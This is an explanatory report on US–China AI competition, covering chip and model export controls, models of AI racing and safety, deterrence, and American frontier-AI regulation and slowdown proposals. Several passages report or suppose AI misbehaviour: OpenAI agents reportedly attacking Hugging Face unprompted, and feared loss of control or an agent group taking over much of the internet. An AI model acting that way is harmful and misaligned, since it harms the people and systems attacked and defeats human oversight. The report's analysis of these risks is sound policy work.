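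On 26 June Commerce allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it sent a letter withdrawing the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

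The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. One provision Commerce relied on concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The November rule on data centres avoids some of this difficulty because it attaches the licence to the chip, which BIS plainly can control, and treats remote access as a prohibited use of that chip.

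The order treated allied users no better than Chinese ones. It made no exception for Britain, although UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. After 1 July, foreign organisations in Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme were still waiting for the US government to approve wider access to Mythos.

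The suspension lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have had much direct effect on the lag. Its effect on trust may last longer. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the suspension with American control of GPS. Despite decades of alliance, Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, because the United States might deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. A foreign company that fears another suspension has a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model available as a backup.

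### What a chip shortage adds to the lag

The case for chip controls depends on how long they delay Chinese developers, which can be roughly estimated with the earlier model relating compute to time. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and better methods cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year, halving a Chinese developer's compute adds ln 2 / ln(3.3 × 3) years to its lag, or about three and a half months. The lag then stays constant, provided the developer's compute grows as fast as its American competitors'.

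Controls that slow the growth of Chinese compute have a cumulative effect. If Chinese compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year instead of 3.3, the lag would lengthen each year by ln(3.3/2.5) / ln(2.5 × 3) years, or a little under two months. Over five years, that would more than double a six-month lag. The increase in any single year, though, would be smaller than the disagreement between published estimates of the lag.

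The history of the rules also suggests that their effects are delayed. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023, and DeepSeek released V3, trained on those chips, 14 months later. V3 was therefore poor evidence against the controls, though commentators often cited it as such, because it showed what a skilled developer could do with chips that the first version of the controls allowed. By the same reasoning, the November 2026 rule is unlikely to have much effect on released models before the second half of 2027.

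### The case that controls backfire

Critics argue that controls push China to develop alternatives it would otherwise have neglected, most importantly a domestic chip industry. Chinese developers with a free choice would mostly buy Nvidia's chips, which are faster and come with familiar software. Controls remove that competition and give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won, and those sales fund the development of better chips.

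Whether this happens depends largely on the other half of the policy, the controls on chipmaking tools and memory. If these keep Chinese factories from producing enough good chips, Huawei will be unable to meet demand, and Chinese developers will remain short of compute. If the factories overcome these controls, the chip controls will have helped to create a competitor to Nvidia. Meituan says it has done a training run on Chinese chips, which is a sign of progress if true. BIS has also tried to discourage the use of Huawei's AI chips, warning in May 2025 that anyone who uses them risks violating American rules.

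China wanted its own chips long before the controls. Jin and colleagues themselves note that technological self-reliance was already a national priority in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2016. Lifting the controls would therefore not end China's effort to make its own chips, though it might slow that effort by taking customers away from Chinese chipmakers.

The argument about efficiency is weaker. A chip shortage gives Chinese developers more reason to find ways to train models with less compute, but American developers can use the published methods too, with several times as many chips. These methods therefore do little to reduce the American advantage.

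Controls may also have encouraged Chinese developers to release open weights, since a shortage of chips makes it harder for them to serve customers themselves. Open releases could increase China's influence even if its models remained months behind, so the controls could preserve the American technical lead while American developers lost some of the market.

### What the containment study found

Jin and colleagues tried to test the link between American policy and China's open models by counting forks on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. The researchers compared activity in the five weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

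Around these dates, forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week among programmers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference, about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks, was largest around the export controls. The researchers also compared these projects with unrelated ones, which helps to rule out a general increase in Chinese activity on the site as the explanation.

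The study's method of locating programmers has a serious flaw. The researchers did not know where most programmers were, so they used the time of day. They counted every fork made before 18:00, three-quarters of the day, as Chinese and every later one as American. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public archive, the Chinese hours include the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The longer period alone could make the Chinese increase about three times as large as the American one, but not twelve times as large.

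Programmers could have been responding to AI releases in the same weeks rather than to American policy. Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act became law, and the projects studied came from a list of generative-AI software in general. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after that month's controls.

The study also reports that after October 2022, Chinese research turned towards methods that save compute. But its chart shows the difference between the numbers of Chinese and American papers on each topic, not each topic's share of Chinese AI research. That difference would also grow if Chinese researchers published more papers on every topic.

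The findings on the spread of Chinese models are more reliable. Researchers in the two countries mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates, but the models almost never appear in American patents. This could be partly because American patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, but Jin and colleagues suggest that companies also avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons.

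So the study doesn't show that export controls caused China's open ecosystem to grow, and it claims only an association. A more convincing test would use programmers' actual locations and include countries such as South Korea and Japan, which share China's working hours but did not face the controls. It would also check whether similar jumps appear around dates when American policy didn't change. Even then, the number of forks would be weak evidence of whether the controls had preserved the lead in capability.

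### How to tell whether the controls work

A constant lag does not show whether the controls preserve the lead. They may have kept China from catching up, or Chinese developers may be getting all the chips they need by other means. The controls may also be causing a shortage that Chinese developers make up for with better methods and distillation.

Prices would help separate these explanations. If renting an H100 cost much more in China than in Singapore, that would be good evidence of a shortage. Similar prices would suggest that smuggled, licensed or domestic chips were meeting the demand. Limits on how much customers can use a model would also point to a shortage, particularly if Chinese developers imposed them while American ones did not.

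Training compute is another useful check, since outsiders can estimate it for many Chinese models. If a Chinese model matches an American one from six months earlier but took far less compute to train, the developer probably had to economise and succeeded. If it took about as much compute as the American one, the controls had not deprived the developer of the compute it needed for that model.

The policy changes offer natural experiments. If large numbers of H200s reach China and the lag doesn't shrink over the following year or so, chips were probably not the main constraint. The November rule should work in the opposite direction, slowing developers that rely heavily on chips rented in Malaysia or Singapore compared with Chinese competitors that have their own chips at home. That comparison is more informative than the national lag because both groups can use the same published methods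 and copy the same American models.

For now, the best evidence that the controls matter is the effort Chinese companies make to get around them. They would have little reason to use smugglers, foreign subsidiaries and data centres in Malaysia if they could get enough good chips at home. The same activity shows that companies can evade the controls, and nobody can say how much of the intended shortage remains without reliable figures for smuggled and rented chips.

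## Are the United States and China in a race to build advanced AI?

The United States and China compete in AI, but they are probably not racing towards the same goal. American developers openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a competent person. The Chinese government has mainly tried to spread the use of AI throughout its economy, although Chinese developers have lately shown more interest in the most advanced systems. Calling the competition a race also implies that whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage, and nobody has yet built a system that would show whether this is true.

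Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the usual view in Washington that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so the United States should go as fast as it can and deny China chips. Someone can accept that the countries compete and reject the rest of this view. If the United States spent a few months on safety tests, it could lose the contest if being first does bring a permanent advantage, but otherwise it would lose some customers and some prestige.

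### How the two countries compete

Both governments describe AI as a contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI was the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*.

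The United States and China also compete for other countries' support. The United States has started Pax Silica, an initiative to build supply chains for AI, chips and minerals among trusted partners. Reuters reported in August that the United States was preparing to warn dozens of countries that joining a rival Chinese framework could exclude them from an American-led coalition (Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting*). A month earlier, Xi Jinping had presented China as the champion of a new global AI order built on open-source technology (AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026)).

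The economic race is a contest over customers, suppliers and rules, with no obvious end. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares winning it to securing oil, and winning the military race to building nuclear weapons. Only the military race gives much reason to think that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

### What the Americans are aiming for

OpenAI and its American competitors say they want to build AGI, and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to. The US government's aim is less clear. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to have it would dominate the others. In 2024 the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, recommended a programme like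 the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) noted that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians just wanted to keep a general technological advantage.

The Trump administration has been divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks defined victory as the world running on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips to China rather than withhold them. The decision to allow H200 sales fits his definition much better than it fits a race to AGI.

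The American companies are racing one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that this was the only race to AGI under way. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changes often, which partly supports their argument. A leading developer that paused for two months would probably lose first place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up.

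### The case that China wants wide use

China's main AI policy is the AI Plus plan of August 2025. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes its goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, which is a target for how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is. Transformer reports that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, but its only commitment on general AI is to "explore development paths".

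Chinese officials tend to compare AI with earlier technologies that spread slowly through the whole economy. The country's top economic planning body has likened it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Huang Xiaozhen, who runs MiniMax's business sales, expects it to become "like water, electricity or coal" (ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026)). The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than the English term.

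China has domestic reasons for this emphasis. Its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and the number of people over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots and software could do some of the work of people who retire.

The Chinese government's spending also doesn't look like an all-out push for AGI. Transformer's strongest evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need, especially when chips are scarce. In January 2026 Xi warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI, after earlier projects had left data centres idle, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*.

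### The case that China also wants the most advanced systems

At the same meeting, Xi called AI an "epoch-making" transformation and asked for a "whole-of-nation" effort. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to New York Times reporting cited in Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. In 2025, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. The money could serve either aim, because factories and hospitals also benefit from better models.

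Chinese developers have been more explicit than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is out of date, since Chinese developers raised far more money in 2026, and a company can also want to build AGI before it can afford to.

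*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a forum post from November, provides the newest evidence. It reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems) "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. Some readers took this as the journal's own view rather than new policy, and the article did not call for slowing down.

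The Chinese government still seems to prioritise wide use of AI, while several leading Chinese companies also want to build AGI. These aims don't conflict much, because revenue from customers funds research and better models attract customers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that China was not racing was well supported in 2025, but they relied partly on the scepticism of Chinese policy advisers, which may since have faded. Public documents also couldn't reveal a secret programme, but it would need a great many chips, which Chinese companies are already short of, so outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing it.

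### Would arriving first bring a lasting advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a small lead in AI would be decisive in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make years of progress in months. He argued that a country slightly ahead at that point would soon be far ahead, and could use its better AI to build weapons its rival could not counter. Some analysts fear, for example, that superintelligence could find every hidden missile submarine or build an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the other side unable to retaliate.

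A small lead in time could become a large lead in capability if AI progress sped up. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a six-month lead equals about 7 points. If AI researchers made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would equal about 70 points, more than the 41 points gained in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

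But the follower would also speed up once it had similar systems, so the leader would have about six months to do something irreversible. In that time, it would have to design weapons, build them and be confident enough to rely on them against a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the other side's countermeasures. Spies could also shorten the six months by stealing the leader's methods or its model.

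The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a technological lead is hard to turn into permanent dominance. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, Chinese AI developers will probably catch up in much the same way unless the advantage is decisive immediately. A lasting advantage is possible, but only if AI progress accelerates extremely fast and AI is quickly converted into military power, and neither has happened so far.

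### A model of racing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition would affect safety if the first powerful AI did matter that much. In the model, n teams try to build it. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

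Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Another parameter, μ, sets how much the result depends on skill. The larger μ is, the less a team gains by cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s instead of s(1 − e), so it gains εse/μ. It loses ε/n from the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two bitter enemies (n = 2, e = 1)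 with μ = 1 would each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster would be 50%.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. The second team can win only by setting its own safety Δ below s. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e.

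The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more. The paper's most surprising result is that the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But more information doesn't always increase the danger. In the second row, teams that know all the capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five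 cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one rival.

Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and that the United States could use some of it for safety. The formula Δ/e, the lead divided by enmity, partly supports him, because a longer lead allows more caution in the model. But if enmity doubles, the leader needs twice the lead to take the same precautions, so a policy that lengthens the lead while making the rival more hostile may gain nothing. The relevant lead is also the one over the nearest competitor. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that is usually another American company, so holding China back does not lengthen that lead.

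The model leaves out a lot. The teams choose once and cannot inspect one another or make agreements. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI will be transformative, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

### When caution fails

A smaller example with invented numbers shows why the size of the prize matters so much. Each government can have its developers be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 60. If either rushes, there is a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If there is no disaster, a country that rushes alone wins, and if both rush, each has an even chance of winning.

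Suppose that winning brings a lasting advantage, with a payoff of 100 for the winner and 20 for the loser. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is careful** | 60, 60 | 16, 80 |
| **The US rushes** | 80, 16 | 48, 48 |

The United States does better by rushing whatever China does (80 instead of 60 if China is cautious, 48 instead of 16 if China rushes), and the same is true for China. So both rush and get 48, when both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would rush even if it were certain the other would be cautious, so trust doesn't solve it. Only penalties, or something else that changes the payoffs, would stop them from rushing.

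Now suppose that the advantage is temporary, worth 70 to the winner and 50 to the loser.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The US is careful** | 60, 60 | 40, 56 |
| **The US rushes** | 56, 40 | 48, 48 |

Each country still does better to rush if the other rushes, but it now does better to be careful if the other is careful. This is an assurance game, in which caution fails only because the governments doubt each other. Each should be careful if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will be. Inspections and shared test results could give them that confidence without the need for penalties.

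A greater risk of disaster, like a smaller prize, can turn the dilemma into an assurance game. Even with the lasting advantage, this happens once the risk of disaster from rushing is above 40%. Much of the disagreement about racing is about the size of the prize and the risk of disaster, and nobody has good estimates of either.

Chinese officials show some concern about rogue AI. NDTV's *Explained* reports that an official safety framework from September 2024 included the possibility of AI competing with humans for control, and Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. VandeHei's claim that China does not worry about rogue AI is therefore too strong, although China's security officials seem to worry more about threats to Communist Party rule.

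In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced models. The Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, said the call had a "hidden agenda" to hold back China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*. The suspicion is understandable because Anthropic supports export controls. Mint reports that Chinese developers and regulators do not intend to slow down while they are behind.

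### Deterrence and the dangers of racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence as an alternative to both racing and trust. They accept that superintelligence could bring decisive power, so they expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's project that gets close to it, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also warn that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Earlier that year Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

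A threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell when the other is close to building advanced AI. American developers sometimes keep their best models in-house for months, so China might not know until too late. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Even an uncertain threat could encourage some caution, because data centres are expensive and hard to protect. But it would also encourage both sides to hide their work, which would make the threat less reliable.

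Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three dangers. The United States could lose it. Fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Developers in a hurry could build a superintelligence that nobody controls, in which case neither country wins. Given the American lead, losing looks the least likely of the three for now. Loss of control is the most serious, and the racing model explains how competition could make it more likely.

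They also question the steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to make China accept American safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. It also requires an American government that cares about safety. A monopoly on superintelligence could protect the country from a foreign dictator, but it could also help a domestic one.

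Defenders of racing can reply that American restraint would achieve little if China carried on. That is a good reply if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and China is close behind. It is much weaker if China is six months behind and mostly wants better factories, because the United States could then delay somewhat without losing its lead.

Rendall and colleagues favour safety research that helps whichever country builds superintelligence first, even if only one country does the research. No government wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is limited because a method for making an AI follow instructions may also make it more useful to a rival.

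### Does talk of a race help to start one?

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have since used the same argument to seek military contracts and oppose regulation.

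As early as 2019, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* argued that an AI race makes precautions and cooperation less likely even if it is only a narrative. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the most persistent critic, describes the story of a race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". AI companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false. The critics are also less independent of one another than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the research behind Transformer's article and the piece in The Wire China, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of their account.

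The payoff example shows how talk of a race could create one. In both tables, rushing is the best response to a country that rushes. If the United States rushes because it believes the advantage would last, China should rush too, even if it believes the advantage would be temporary and would have preferred caution. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum essay, points out that supporters of racing therefore have to show that it is the best option for the United States even after rivals react.

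Some evidence suggests that China is reacting to American actions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect". China has also responded to past exclusion by building its own satellite navigation system and space station.

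But these reactions are mostly to American actions, especially the chip controls, and not to the word "race". China's 2017 plan also came before most of the American talk of a race, so that talk can't have created the competition, though it could still have changed what China is competing for. For example, American rhetoric may have prompted Chinese developers' recent interest in self-improving AI, but they may simply have seen how well AI-assisted research was working at OpenAI and Anthropic.

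If China decided to race for AGI, the government's use of chips would probably show it. The government would have to take chips from companies that serve ordinary customers and give them to one or two developers. It might also stop those developers from publishing their best models, though a company may also keep a model closed for commercial reasons.

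## Does competition with China justify lighter rules for American developers?

Competition with China is a poor reason to oppose the rules American developers face today, because those rules hardly slow them down. It is a much better reason to doubt that the United States could slow AI development on its own for a year or more. American law also matters abroad, because a few state and federal rules can reach all five American frontier developers, whose models people use in nearly every country. Users in Britain or India get whatever protection that law provides, though they have no vote on it.

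### What American law requires

Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models, so states have acted first. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small relative to the revenue of a developer like Anthropic, at $65 billion a year.

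New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 315 in Illinois is a third state measure aimed at frontier developers. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

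President Trump wants a single federal standard to replace state AI rules. In November 2025 he wrote that China could "easily catch" the United States otherwise, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025). The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December he signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an inconsistent and costly set of state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but only Congress can replace them with a federal standard. The White House has proposed a framework that would do this without creating a new regulator, according to the summary of *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policy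 documents. The framework's prospects probably worsened in the November 2026 elections, since Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Actualno.com's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which the government reviews frontier models, but the administration did not publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of AI policy advocates in September, asked Trump to release the text. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'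 AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Breaking California's law can also bring a small fine.

### The argument from China

Trump has made the argument most often. In September 2026, when several AI executives asked for a slowdown, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted "to keep it that way". He also called their warnings a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong, intelligent president (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted developers held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead, according to Reuters reports cited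 in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026).

Reports of Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on a key word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist regulation". The second version sounds like an objection to international rules only. But in both reports he also opposes anything that would "control and stifle" superintelligence, and that would include American laws.

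Some people who want more regulation accept part of the argument. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentioned the objection that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies, and called it "absolutely correct".

The best argument for lighter rules is that American developers are only months ahead, and Chinese developers would catch up while the Americans completed tests, reports and approvals. This assumes that the Chinese government would not impose matching delays; whether Chinese developers really face lighter rules is a separate question. If a Chinese developer took the lead, American safety law would not govern the most capable model in the world, and anyone might be able to download it. American rules would then have delayed the danger a little and put an authoritarian government in charge of the technology. On this argument,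 the lead also gives the United States room to be careful later, when models are more dangerous, so the country should not lose it to paperwork now.

The argument for lighter rules depends on four claims: rules would slow American developers, the delay would be large compared with China's lag, China would not slow down as well, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules would prevent. If any of these is false, the argument fails. Whether they are true depends a great deal on the rule, such as whether it is a reporting duty or a two-year slowdown.

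### The developers who asked for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading American developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

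The signatories acknowledged that no developer could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The request for an international effort follows from the same problem, because an agreement among American companies would stop them from undercutting one another but leave Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek free to continue.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet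 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps. Developers would let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees, and governments would require this of any company that didn't volunteer. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

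Amodei is closer to the administration on China than his call for a slowdown suggests. He wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" because a longer lead would let them slow down safely (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). To lengthen it, he supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as measures against smuggling, model theft and distillation. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would make China more willing to negotiate, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The two countries could start with a ban on AI help with biological weapons and mandatory testing before release, and later agree on a limit on how fast AI may improve itself.

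Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed support. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an established company shapes the rules to hold back newer ones. He wrote that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

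Sacks is right that they could, but each would then fall behind the other American companies, which are usually much closer competitors than any Chinese one. A law that delayed all of them equally would barely change their relative positions. Only foreign competitors would gain, and they are months behind.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. The law would also let the government block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next one. As quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he would let states go beyond the federal rules in most areas, which puts him at odds with the White House.

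Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also paused general releases of new frontier models, though it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only weeks earlier. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied within hours with its own proposal for flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, did not visibly slow down.

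These companies' motives are mixed. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in November, and strict rules could burden its smaller competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, objects that when only large companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies get to write them (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). California's revenue threshold partly addresses this objection, since a start-up doesn't have to comply until it is large. Anthropic would also lose a great deal if a federal agency blocked its best model.

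### How much time would the rules cost?

The state laws delay developers very little, because training continues while staff write the required plans and reports. The major developers already test their models before release, as thezvi points out. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic wrote one risk framework for California's law and keeps another as its own policy, which suggests that a company can satisfy the law without changing much. But a law that changes little also prevents little harm, so this weakens the case for the law as well as the case against it.

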